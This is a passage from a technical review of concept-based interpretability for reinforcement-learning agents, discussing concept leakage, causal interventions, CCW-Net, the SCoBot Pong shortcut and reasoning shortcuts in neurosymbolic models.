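| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, a quarter of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images labelled by CLIP, a vision-language model | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images labelled by Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

In the last row, the correct rule does barely better than guessing, while the learned classifier is perfect. The scores contain enough information to identify every class, but not in the form their names suggest, and the classifier has learned to use that information anyway. Its accuracy alone would give no reason to suspect a problem.

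Random labelling errors did little damage because they mostly cancel out during training, but systematic errors do not. If a labelling model applies the label "boat" to every scene that contains water, the fitted score will respond to water. This matters for agents such as Wen and colleagues' grocery robot, whose concept labels came from a vision-language model. Checking a random sample of those labels by hand would show how many are wrong, but a designer also needs to know whether the errors correlate with particular features of the scene.

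When the concept labels come from another dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell that dataset's images from the task's images. The more easily it can tell them apart, the less the concept scores should be trusted. This measure needs no concept labels for the task, and in their artificial images its correlation with the actual errors was above 0.9.

They also note that error and leakage in concept scores can each occur without the other. If a binary variable for "the door is locked" really tracks the door's colour, passing on only a yes or no doesn't correct that, and neither does keeping the residual independent of the variable. The mistake would show only on doors whose colour wrongly predicts whether they are locked.

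## Whether the action depends on the named concept

A variable can track exactly what its name describes and still play no part in choosing the action. To find out whether it does, researchers overwrite the variable and compare what the agent does before and after. Write c for the predicted concept values, r for the residual if there is one, and v for the new value of concept i. The effect of the concept in one situation is then

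effect of i = f(c with c_i ← v, r) − f(c, r)

If the actions are categories such as "tag" or "turn left", f gives a probability for each, and the effect is the change in those probabilities. Averaging the effect over many situations can be misleading, because a concept that makes the agent turn left in some situations and right in others may have an average effect of zero. Counting how often the action changes avoids this problem.

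It also matters whether one measures the agent's next action or the result of a whole game. Ye and colleagues measured both. In their grid game, changing only the value for whether the door is open is enough to change the agent's next move. In another test, they randomly changed a fifth of the concept values, and the agent lost much of its reward. They then restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the most helpful, and the reward rose. The effect on a whole game depends on the environment as well as the policy, because a different move changes what the agent observes later.

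### Splitting an effect into parts

Suppose the situation changes, for example because the attackers move from the right side of the arena to the left, and the defender's action changes too. How much of that change came through the named concepts? Mediation analysis, a method from epidemiology and economics, splits the total effect (TE) as follows:

TE = DE + IE_1 + IE_2 + … + IE_J + IE_μ

The direct effect, DE, is the change in the action when the situation changes but the concepts keep their old values. In a policy with a residual, this effect goes through the residual. Each indirect effect, IE_j, is the change in the action when concept j takes its new value and the other concepts keep their old ones. The last term, IE_μ, is the effect the concepts have only in combination.

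Suppose a defender's pull to the left is 2 × Strategy + 1 × Orientation + 3 × residual, and all three inputs go from 0 to 1. The pull increases by 6, and Strategy and Orientation, the two named concepts, account for 3 of that, or half of the change.

The combined term, IE_μ, matters when a rule requires two conditions at once. For example, a defender might tag an attacker only if the attacker is both in range and the defender's target. If both values start at "no", changing either one alone to "yes" doesn't produce a tag, but changing both does. Both indirect effects are then zero, and IE_μ is the whole effect. A test that overwrites one concept at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

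In a policy without a residual, DE is zero by design, but the shares of the individual concepts still have to be measured.

### What the tag defenders used

Zabounidis and colleagues tested their defenders in three ways: they forced single concepts to fixed values, retrained the policy with fewer concepts, and corrected the concepts on real robots. These tests measure different things, so their results only seem to conflict.

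Forcing the concepts' values showed that Strategy changes the team's direction and that Range prompts tagging. The attackers' script does not depend on the value forced on Strategy, so the team's change of direction must come from that value.

The table shows the win rates of policies that had only some of the concepts from the start. It also shows the results of correcting only those concepts in the full two-a-side policy on real robots. Without corrections, the full policy won 25% of its games on real robots.

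| Concepts | Retrained with only these, two-a-side | Retrained with only these, three-a-side | Real robots, only these corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 83% | 74% | 95% |
| All except Strategy | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Orientation and Position | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| Range, Strategy and Target | 23% | 27% | 20% |

In simulation, adding Range, Strategy and Target to Orientation and Position raised the win rate by three points with two robots per side and by two points with three. Adding Orientation and Position to the other three concepts raised it by 60 and 47 points, respectively. With about 100 games per policy, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. Range, Strategy and Target include the concepts most like a belief about the opponents' plans and most like an intention, yet they contributed almost nothing measurable to winning. Nearly all the contribution came from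 Orientation and Position, which come close to restating the observation.

This doesn't contradict the result of forcing Strategy. A newly trained policy can learn to do without a concept that an existing policy uses. The full policy may also go left because of Strategy even if the angles to the attackers would have made it go left a moment later. In that case Strategy is part of why it went left, even though the team would win about as often without it.

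Concept predictions were much worse on the real robots than in simulation. In the policy without a residual, the error rate for Strategy rose from 7% to 53%, and the mean squared error on Orientation rose from 0.10 to 3.48. When an algorithm supplied the true values of all five concepts at every step, this policy's win rate rose from 25% to 95%. In the policy with a residual, the same correction lowered the win rate from 10% to 0%.

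This comparison can't establish that the residual carried the bad information past the corrections, though Zabounidis and colleagues suspect something of the kind and it may be true. The policy with a residual has only Range, Strategy and Target to correct. Correcting just those three in the policy without a residual lowered its win rate too, from 25% to 20%. The fair comparison is therefore between a fall of five points without a residual and a fall of ten with one. With only 20 real games per condition, the fall from 2 wins to none could easily be chance, although the rise from 5 wins to 19 is far too large to be.

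On the real robots, the policy without a residual got Target wrong 92% of the time, whereas guessing randomly between two attackers would be wrong half the time. Correcting Target produced no large gain, which hints that it may not guide the chase. But in that test the policy's values for the angles and distances were still badly wrong, and a defender can't do much with knowing whom to chase if it doesn't know where they are. It therefore remains open whether Target works as an intention.

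### Teams that only seemed to coordinate

Grupen used interventions to learn something that reward alone can't show, which is whether the members of a team are working together. His policies have no residual, and he defines the effect of a concept by the reward the team loses:

effect of i = E[total reward] − E[total reward with concept i replaced]

In the simplest case the replacement value is zero.

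One experiment trained ten teams of two agents to cook tomato soup in a kitchen with a set of ingredients and tools on each side, so that teammates could either divide the work or each cook alone. Everything an agent's concept layer predicted about its teammate was then replaced. The reward collapsed in one team, where one agent fetched tomatoes and the other carried dishes and delivered soup. It barely changed in another, where the agents cooked on opposite sides. Those two agents still predicted concepts about each other, as their training required. Their concept layers would have suggested that they were monitoring each other, but their success didn't depend on the predictions.

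Grupen then replaced the teammate concepts one at a time in a team that did coordinate. Only the direction the teammate was facing mattered. To check whether an unfamiliar replacement value had confused the network, he repeated the test with directions the agents had encountered in ordinary play, and the result was the same. When he trained new teams without that concept, they came to rely on whether the teammate was holding soup. The explanation that agents coordinate by watching which way the other one faces therefore applies to the particular agents he trained, since the cooking task doesn't require it.

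He also replaced each agent's concepts about itself, reasoning that an agent doing useful work needs to know where it is. This sharply reduced the team's reward when both agents contributed, but when one agent stood still for the whole game, replacing its concepts had no effect on the reward. In a game of capture the flag, the drops in performance also suggested what role each agent played. One agent did worse only when he replaced its concepts about itself, the opposing attacker and its own flag, as one would expect of a defender. Its teammate depended on its concepts about both flags and every other player.

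The lazy agent illustrates a weakness of measuring effects by reward. Zero effect on reward can mean that the concept didn't influence the action, or that it did but the action made no difference to the team. An agent that paces in a corner according to its predicted position would show the same zero effect as one that ignores its position. Recording actions as well as reward would distinguish the two agents.

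Reward can also suggest dependence where there is none. In a game called Clean Up, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Under intervention, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 moved together, and the two agents spent more time idle and ended up closer to each other, as if a partnership had been disrupted. To check, Grupen fitted a regression that links interventions with similar outcomes. The regression showed no link between agent 1's concepts about agent 2 and agent 2's concepts about agent 1, but a strong one between two of agent 1's other concepts, the nearest pollution and the direction agent 4 was facing.

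Agent 4 was cleaning the river, and agent 1 was using those two concepts to decide when to move in and eat the apples that appeared in the area agent 4 had left. Replacing either concept made agent 1 go astray and collide with agent 2. Agent 2 lost reward because agent 1 was in its way, not because of its own concepts. Grupen used the regression to decide where to look, but it only marks interventions with similar outcomes, so it couldn't have established this chain of events on its own.

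### Training concepts to carry the effect

All of these tests measure a policy after training. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) made the effects a target of training. Their system, CCW-Net, freezes a trained policy and adds a concept layer and a new action rule that learn to imitate the policy's actions. Its explanations therefore describe the imitation, and apply to the original policy only if both work the same way.

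CCW-Net represents each concept by a short list of numbers, a vector, instead of a single value. The vector's length runs from 0 to 1 and measures how present the concept is. Its direction can express how the concept applies in the current situation. Only the length has a label, so a lot of other information can leak through the direction. The network has no residual, and a concept with a vector of zero adds nothing to the action.

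Let M_j be the vector for concept j, M all the vectors together and h the action rule. Write h(0) for the output when every vector is zero, and h(M_j alone) for the output when every vector except M_j is zero. Let M̃_j be a substitute for M_j, drawn from a separate model that has learned what the vector would look like if the concept's label were the opposite. Finally, let Y be the expert's action. Rountree and colleagues impose three conditions:

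Necessity: h(M with M̃_j in place of M_j) = h(M), for every absent concept j

Sufficiency: h(0) + Σ over present j of [h(M_j alone) − h(0)] = Y

Independence: h(M) − h(0) = Σ over all j of [h(M_j alone) − h(0)]

The first condition is that absent concepts should have no influence, the second is that the present concepts should be enough to reproduce the expert's action, and the third is that the concepts' contributions should add up without any combined term. Training penalises the squared gap between the two sides of each equation. It also penalises a present concept that accounts for less than an equal share of the effect, since otherwise one concept could account for all of it.

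The first condition, "necessity," requires that the agent's action stay the same when an absent concept is switched on. The name is odd because, in ordinary usage, a concept is necessary for an action if the agent would have acted differently without it.

Rountree and colleagues tested the system on three tasks. In the first, one aircraft follows another through manoeuvres using pitch and roll commands. The concepts are pilots' terms: "lead pursuit" (the nose points ahead of the other aircraft), "lag pursuit" (it points behind), "climb" and "dive". Exactly one of each pair is present at any moment. The second task is a driving game with the concepts "left", "right" and "straight", and the third is identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes. The main result is the share of the measured effect that passes through concepts that are present.

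| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the causal conditions | Earlier concept model | Share if every concept counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Driving | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% | 33% |
| Birds | not trained | 91.3% | 41.6% | about 6% |

The earlier model for the aircraft and the car is CW-Net, a similar wrapper by Kenny and colleagues that uses one number per concept. It predicted the aircraft concepts with 91% accuracy on the first pair and 98% on the second, but the effect on the action was spread as evenly as if the labels didn't matter. This strongly supports the sceptics' claim that accurate prediction of a concept is little evidence that the agent uses it.

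Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, in which absent concepts have vectors near zero. The three conditions added about six points for the aircraft and two for the car, and the car's gain is smaller than the variation between training runs.

The causal conditions mattered much more when the researchers added a placebo to the aircraft's list, a concept that should play no part in flying. Without the conditions, the placebo accounted for 98.2% of the measured effect, even though the real concepts were as accurate as before. With them, it still accounted for 28.2%. In the version without the conditions, the four real concepts therefore described the manoeuvre correctly but had almost no effect on the controls. In a larger version of the model, making 10% of the training labels wrong reduced the present concepts' share of the effect from 97.3% to 71.6%, while accuracy on lead and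 lag pursuit went from 96.4% to 96.2%.

### What the percentages measure

The 94.5% figure comes from comparing two groups of similar moments in flight that differ in one label, such as lead pursuit and climb versus lead pursuit and dive. It is a narrower measure than the share of the aircraft's behaviour that its stated concepts explain. The researchers build mixtures that take some concept vectors from one group and some from the other, and record how far each vector moves the output. They then average over every order in which the vectors could be switched, which divides combined effects fairly between the concepts.

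For the aircraft, however, a concept's score comes only from comparisons in which its own label stays the same. When climb changes to dive, the vectors for lead and lag pursuit also shift slightly, and the score records which of them moves the controls more. A high percentage means that the absent concept's vector moves the controls less than the present one's. The score leaves out the effect of switching from climb to dive, and because it is a share, it doesn't show how large the movements are. Since the present concept's label hasn't changed either, its effect on the controls must come from something in its vector that the yes-or-no label doesn't capture.

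The driving result also came with less accurate imitation of the original driver. CCW-Net with one number per concept had an average squared error of 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both could complete the track. Using 16 numbers per concept reduced CCW-Net's error to 0.0025, but the share of the present concept fell to 75.3%.

The test on the bird models was simpler. It set each attribute to "absent" in turn and added up the changes in the output. None of these models was trained with the causal conditions, so the gap between 91.3% and 41.6% reflects the architecture alone. The ordinary concept model predicted 97.7% of the attributes correctly, yet more than half of the total change in its output came from attributes labeled absent.

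That finding counts less against the ordinary model than it seems to, because an average photograph has about 7 attributes present and 105 absent. On average, each present attribute therefore carried about 6% of the effect and each absent one about 0.6%. The model's 97.7% accuracy is also less impressive than it seems, because always answering "absent" would be right about 94% of the time. The model still gets two or three attributes wrong per photograph. Some of these will be absent attributes that it predicted were present, and the test counts any effect they have as an effect of absent concepts, even though the model was acting on its predictions. CCW-Net got 99.6% of the attributes right and so had fewer such cases. Both models probably benefited from an image network that had already been trained on about four-fifths of the test photographs, so their accuracies would be lower on new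 birds.

### When a concept's absence is the reason

The absence of a concept is often a good reason for a decision, but Rountree and colleagues treat any effect of an absent concept as a fault. For example, a defender holds back from tagging because no attacker is in range, and a birdwatcher rules out a cardinal because the bird has no crest.

In the aircraft and driving tasks, the labels hide the difficulty. "Lead pursuit" is absent exactly when "lag pursuit" is present, so any effect of one's absence can be credited to the other's presence. The range concept in the game of tag has no such counterpart unless the designer adds a "nobody in range" concept.

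The necessity condition, which requires that switching on an absent concept leave the action unchanged, is the hardest to accept here. When Zabounidis and colleagues forced Range to "yes", the defenders tagged far more often. The researchers rightly took this as evidence that Range has meaning for the policy. Under the necessity condition, training would penalise the defenders for this change in behaviour.

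The necessity condition would also conflict with the other two if contributions always added up, because switching on "dive" would then add its usual contribution and change the output. All three conditions can hold together only because independence applies to combinations that occur in flight, while necessity tests having "climb" and "dive" both on, which never occurs. As a result, if the model wrongly reports a climb, a person who switches on "dive" but forgets to switch off "climb" may see no change in the output.

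Rountree and colleagues could reply that a rule can take account of a concept's absence without giving that absence any effect. The rule's output when all concepts are zero, h(0), is its default, which can be "don't tag". An attacker in range then changes the action, and without one the default remains. This description is reasonable, but it makes the score depend on wording. If the designer replaced "in range" with its opposite, "out of range", the defender could behave identically, but the effect would move from an absent concept to a present one.

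The test on birds can't show whether the rule uses absent attributes, because setting an attribute to "absent" changes nothing when its value is already zero. The ordinary model's score reflects the effect of small leftover values and mistaken predictions. Testing whether a missing crest was part of the reason requires switching the crest on and checking whether the predicted species changes.

Other designs let absence count openly. The StarCraft agents of Sun and colleagues have two vectors for each concept, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent, and mix them according to the probability p that it is present:

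c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

An absent concept thus has something of its own to contribute to the action, and an intervention can test whether it does.

### Causes without names

An agent's actions can also depend on a variable that nobody can name, the reverse of an accurate concept with no influence. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, built such variables for an agent that plays Go on a 7×7 board. A standard algorithm sorted the trained network's internal activity into 64 clusters of similar positions. Pravetz then trained a new policy whose only input is the number of the current cluster. The algorithm used no human labels, and the clusters have numbers instead of names.

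To test whether the cluster number influences the move, Pravetz replaced it with five alternatives in each of 500 positions. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. Some effect was inevitable because the cluster number is the policy's only input. The policy amounts to a table with 64 rows, and the percentage measures how often two rows lead to different moves once the rules have excluded the illegal ones. Still, these variables pass a test of dependence that the concepts of Grupen's solo cooks failed, but saying that the agent moved because of cluster 16 explains very little to a reader.

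How often a cluster occurs is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Pravetz had the agent play random legal moves whenever a given cluster occurred. This reduced the win rate from 100% to 90.6% for cluster 47, which covers 33% of positions, and to 51.8% for cluster 16, which covers only 15.4%.

Someone could perhaps name cluster 16 after studying its positions, but the name might fit only that run, because the groupings agreed only in part when Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The opponent was also so weak that a policy using the same cluster for every position, and so never responding to the board, beat it in 97.2% of games. A large drop in wins therefore doesn't show that cluster 16 represents a strategy a Go player would recognise.

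The same method failed on the Atari game Breakout, where the player has to keep a ball in the air. The clusters group still images, which don't show which way the ball is moving, so positions that call for opposite moves end up in the same cluster. The new policy chose each move about as often as the original agent did overall, and scored no better than random play. This shows a limit of the argument from design, because the policy learned to make almost no use of the cluster number even though all its information had to pass through it.

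The concepts in the StarCraft agents fall between named and unnamed, because the concept variables feed directly into the estimated value of each action but are named only afterwards. To name them, Sun and colleagues look at how strongly each concept affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, then match parts to concepts. In one run, this matched a variable called Concept 9 to a particular enemy unit. During a battle, the variable's activity rose abruptly just as the agents began a coordinated counter-attack.

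This evidence is suggestive, but naming Concept 9 and establishing its role in the agent's decisions require different evidence. The matching shows which part of the observation the concept helps to reconstruct, but not how it affects the choice of action, which goes through another part of the network. The timing shows that the concept and the attack occurred together, but this would also happen if seeing the enemy had triggered each of them separately.

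A simple experiment would be to hold Concept 9 at its earlier level when the counter-attack would begin and see whether the agents still attack. The result would need careful interpretation because, in these agents, the concepts also determine how much weight each concept receives. Changing Concept 9 would therefore affect the agents' behavior both directly and by altering the influence of the other concepts, and the measured effect would combine the two.

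## Whether the step from concepts to action can be followed

To explain why the agent chose one action rather than another, a reader needs the rule that maps concept values to actions, even if every concept value is accurate, carries no hidden information and affects the action. How much of that rule a person can work out depends on its form and size.

### Four ways to write the same rule

Imagine a defender in the game of tag with three yes-or-no concepts about the nearest attacker: whether it is in range (R), whether it is the defender's target (T), and whether it is close to the goal (G). The defender tags an attacker that is in range and is also either the target or close to the goal. Four kinds of action rule can produce exactly this behaviour:

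- A look-up table lists all eight combinations of values, with "tag" beside three of them.
- A decision tree checks R first and ends at "don't tag" if the answer is no. Otherwise it checks T and, if necessary, G.
- A weighted sum counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and tags if 2R + T + G is at least 3.
- A small neural network computes max(0, R + T − 1) and max(0, R + G − 1), and tags if the two results add up to at least 1.

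Suppose the defender tags an attacker that is in range and is the target but far from the goal. With only three concepts, a patient reader can use any of the four rules to work out that R and T were enough for this decision whatever the value of G, and that changing either of them would have prevented the tag. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard such questions become for a computer as the rule grows.

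| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Are these particular values enough to produce it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of values that is enough? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If only these values are known, how many of the possible cases lead to it? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

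"Easy" means computing time grows only moderately with the size of the rule, and "hard" means that no known method is fast in every case.

Trees are worse than weighted sums for finding the smallest set of values that was enough to produce a decision, which matters a lot for explanation. With a weighted sum, one can rank the values by how strongly they support the decision and keep adding the strongest until the rest could not overturn it. With a tree, the comparisons on the path to the decision are always enough, but some may be unnecessary. If the defender's tree checked G first, it could behave identically, but the path would become "far from the goal, in range, the target, so tag". Someone who gave that path as the explanation would include being far from the goal, which was no part of the reason for tagging and, if anything, counted against it.

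*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) gives fast methods for finding which concepts a tree needs across all its decisions, but finding the smallest reason for a single decision remains hard.

Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, and their results concern the worst case. With only ten yes-or-no concepts, a computer can answer every question in the table by running any action rule, even a neural network, on all 1,024 combinations. With 30 concepts there are over a billion combinations. The tag policies use graded values, which make it impractical to check every combination even for a few concepts.

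### When a tree is too large to read

A person may want to follow one decision or to understand the whole rule. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measured these separately in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. A decision tree with ten full levels contains 1,023 comparisons, but each decision uses only ten. A reader can therefore follow a single decision easily, but may have to read many other branches to predict what the agent would do in other situations.

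Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate larger neural networks. They wrote each policy out as a simple program and measured the program's size and how long it took to choose an action. Decision trees chose actions faster than neural networks, but a network's program could be smaller than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters. Both measures are stand-ins for the effort a person needs to interpret a policy, and size is a crude one. A line that multiplies a speed by −30.83 may be no longer than one that checks whether a distance exceeds 15, but most people would find it harder to interpret.

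Some fairly readable policies solved the Atari game Pong, where the agent received 20 numbers describing the objects on the screen, but none solved Seaquest, where it received 180. A larger decision tree might have succeeded but would have been harder to read. One response is to shorten trees after training. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) does this in steps, so a reader can see which branches were removed at each step and how the score changed.

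### The shortcut in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots whose decisions people can follow from the objects on the screen to the action. A SCoBot works in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects and their properties, such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations from these properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
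3. A decision tree chooses the action from the relations and properties.

Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so the researchers first trained a small neural network to choose actions and then fitted a tree to imitate it. The tree plays in the network's place, so its comparisons are the rule the agent actually follows.

The relations help keep this rule short. A tree needs only one comparison to determine whether the ball is above the paddle if it has the vertical distance between them, but it needs a long series of comparisons with fixed thresholds if it has only their separate heights. Removing the relations made the tree agents worse in six of nine Atari games. It significantly hurt agents with a neural action rule in only one, because a network can calculate the distances itself.

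In a skiing game, the rule looked sensible. At one point the agent steered right because its horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. In Pong, where each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, the researchers were surprised to find that the agent chose its move by comparing the heights of its own paddle and the enemy's, and largely ignored the ball.

The enemy paddle's position indicates the ball's because the game makes the enemy follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between their vertical positions was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the enemy's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

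To confirm what the agent relied on, the researchers made the enemy's paddle invisible but left it in play. The SCoBot's performance fell to about the level of random play, as did that of ordinary deep networks trained on the same game. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had not revealed the problem. They marked the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent playing properly.

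Hiding a paddle is an imperfect test, since an agent might fail just because the screen looks unfamiliar. This matters little for the SCoBot, whose rule people can read, but it weakens the conclusion about deep networks. A second test leaves everything visible but stops the enemy from moving after it has returned the ball, which should make the game easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues ran this test on six kinds of deep agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). Five scored between 5 and 20 in the normal game but between −13 and −18 in the modified one. The sixth, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, so deep agents often learn the shortcut, but not always.

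Delfosse and colleagues corrected the SCoBot by deleting the enemy from its list of objects. The corrected agent could play whether the enemy was visible or hidden. It scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for the uncorrected SCoBot and 16.4 for a deep network. These differences are smaller than the reported variation in each agent's score, so it would have been impossible to tell from the normal score which agent was tracking the ball.

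This is the best case so far for the view that concepts explain an agent's decisions. People read the rule, learned something they had not expected, confirmed it by experiment and knew which concept to remove. The discovery was less new than they believed. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* had already suggested in 2021 that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use the opponent's paddle as an extra cue. But the tree showed directly that this agent did so.

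The conditions were also favourable because the object extractor read positions almost perfectly from the game's memory, leaving little doubt that "enemy height" meant the enemy's height. Deciding which concepts to remove can also be harder than in this case. In Boxing, agents scored 69.0 with concept lists the researchers had shortened, compared with 97.1 with the full list.

Readable concepts did not prevent shortcuts in other games. Blüml and colleagues found that SCoBots lost about 20% of their performance across modified games, the smallest loss of any agent they tested. But SCoBots and other agents that receive lists of objects still did much worse after most gameplay changes. People who practised the original games and then tried 15 of the modified ones improved on 13.

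### Errors that cancel out

The Pong agent's concepts were correct, but it relied on the wrong one. When a model has to learn both its concepts and the rule that uses them, errors in the two can cancel out, so its outputs are still correct. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*.

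In one example, a model is given two handwritten digits and must determine whether their sum is odd. The two concepts are the values of the digits. The training data contain every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can learn to output 1 for any odd digit and 0 for any even one, then subtract the second output from the first, instead of recognizing the digits and adding them.

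| Pair | Is the sum odd? | Learned concept values | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | No | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Odd, odd | No | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Odd, even | Yes | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Even, odd (not in training) | Yes | 0, 1 | −1 |

The model gives the right answer for every training pair, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". But its concepts don't distinguish a 3 from a 7, and its rule subtracts where the task requires addition. The mistake shows up only on the kind of pair missing from the training data.

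Some mismatches are harmless. If a variable labelled "locked" is high when the door is unlocked, and the rule reverses it, then correcting the label makes the explanation true. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore count concepts and rule as correct if they differ from the true ones only by such renaming or reordering. Let g be the true concept values, α(g) the values the model assigns, β its rule and β\* the correct rule. A joint shortcut satisfies

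β(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every g in the training data

although no renaming turns α and β into the true concepts and rule. With digits from 0 to 4, their task allows 64 shortcuts if the designer supplies the correct rule, and about 100,000 if the model has to learn the rule too.

They proved that a model recovers both the concepts and the rule, up to renaming, if five conditions hold:

- The observation determines the true concept values.
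- Those values determine the correct answer.
- The model fits the training data perfectly.
- The rule cannot gain confidence by hedging. If two sets of concept values call for different answers, it is never surer about a mixture of them than about the clearer of the two.
- The task allows no shortcut in which α and β always give definite values instead of probabilities.

The last condition fails easily. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a standard concept model without concept labels on two tasks and scored it from 0 to 1. When the task was to give the exact sum of the digits, which allows no shortcuts, the model scored 0.99 for concepts and 1.00 for the rule. When the task was only to determine whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.90 for its answers, but 0.09 for concepts and 0.54 for the rule. Another model learned its rule for the odd-or-even task as an explicit truth table, and scored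 0.94 for answers but 0.07 for concepts. A reader could follow every step of that rule and still misunderstand the decision, because the concepts used as inputs did not mean what they appeared to mean.

Most concept policies train on concept labels, but these labels don't guarantee that a policy learns the right rule. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this by leaving out the even-then-odd pairs, as in the example. Some models learned from concept labels. For others, the researchers also trained the rule separately, giving it the true concept values and the right answers.

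| Extra training | Score for answers on familiar kinds of pair | Score for answers on even-then-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Concepts and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With concept labels alone, the model could read the digits but often combined them wrongly in the new cases. Pong is similar because the heights of the ball and the enemy were almost perfectly correlated, and, as Bortolotti and colleagues point out, a rule can use either of two strongly correlated concepts. More accurate labels for the ball would not have forced the agent to use it, but training games in which the enemy sometimes stood still would have favored rules that did.

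The proof is harder to apply to agents than to classifiers because several actions are often equally good, so there may be no single correct rule to recover. An agent that passes an obstacle on the left when its designer would have passed it on the right has made no error, but a reader who assumes the designer's rule will misunderstand the agent.

Giving the model the correct rule doesn't solve the problem either. In an experiment in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026), a network had to recognise playing cards but learned only from the total value of a hand. A card's value was its rank times a number for its suit, so the three of clubs (3 × 2) and the two of spades (2 × 3) were both worth 6, and confusing them did not change the total. Five training runs ended with the same accuracy on totals but very different accuracies on the cards.

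A few well-chosen labels can break such ties. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image of each digit to define what each concept looks like. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether a given set of constraints allows shortcuts. A designer would want to know this before trusting the concepts of a model that gives the right answers.

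### Restricting the rule in advance

Some recent designs make the rule easier to follow by limiting which concepts can affect which outputs. They have been tested on image classifiers rather than agents, but the same limits could apply to an action rule.

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) replace the single concept layer with a tree of small ones. An algorithm first groups similar classes, so that one branch might lead to animals and another to vehicles. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts and uses a weighted sum of them to give each branch a probability. This keeps concepts such as "doors", which a flat model may use to recognise cats, out of decisions between animals. Wang and Paschke report that the model is as accurate as flat concept models with the same total number of concepts, although each prediction uses fewer of them.

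The steps are easier to follow than one long sum, but following the likeliest branch at each step does not always lead to the class the model chooses. The model multiplies the probabilities along every path, applies a learned correction for each class and chooses the class with the highest result. Suppose the corrections are equal and the first step gives animals 0.6 and vehicles 0.4. If the animal branch divides evenly into cat and dog, each gets 0.30. If car gets 0.9 of the vehicle branch, it gets 0.36, so the model chooses car. A reader who followed the likeliest branch at each step would end up at cat or dog. In close cases, therefore, an explanation has to include the paths to the classes the model did not choose.

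In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the designer draws a graph of permitted links between concepts and from concepts to outputs. The model, CREAM, has no other connections between them. In a task with clothing pictures, "clothes" can affect "tops", and "tops" is the only concept that can directly affect the answer "T-shirt". If the graph has no path from a concept to an output, a reader knows without running an experiment that the named concept did not influence that output.

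A reader learns much less from a permitted link, because the model may use it heavily or hardly at all. If a designer had drawn such a graph for Pong and allowed both the ball and the enemy to affect the action, that graph would describe both an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the enemy. Deleting the enemy's link would have prevented the shortcut, but Delfosse and colleagues knew to delete the enemy only after reading the rule the agent had learned.

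A clearer rule is less accurate mainly when the concepts are insufficient for the task. SCoBots did about as well as deep networks in most of the nine games, and Kohler and colleagues found that a policy for a moon-landing game could be made more readable, up to a point, without reducing its reward. In the clothing task, "tops" applies equally to T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so no rule that uses only this concept can tell them apart. CREAM can add a residual for such cases, with a penalty that encourages the model to rely on the concepts first. Kalampalikis and colleagues report that this makes it about as accurate as an ordinary network even when concepts are missing. A reader can then see that the model chose "T-shirt" partly because it detected a top, but not why it rejected "pullover", because no named concept accounts for that choice.

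## Whether beliefs and plans found in ordinary networks guide their actions

Most agents have no concept layer. Their training rewards them only for acting well, so researchers have to look for any beliefs or plans afterwards among thousands of unlabeled activations, usually with a probe.

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues made an early attempt in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018). Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Each agent observed 14 numbers, such as its own velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents, and passed them through two hidden layers. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's hidden activity which landmark another agent would end up at. Using the first layer, the probe was right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It was less accurate using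 the second layer or the raw observation, and no better than chance using the agent's output.

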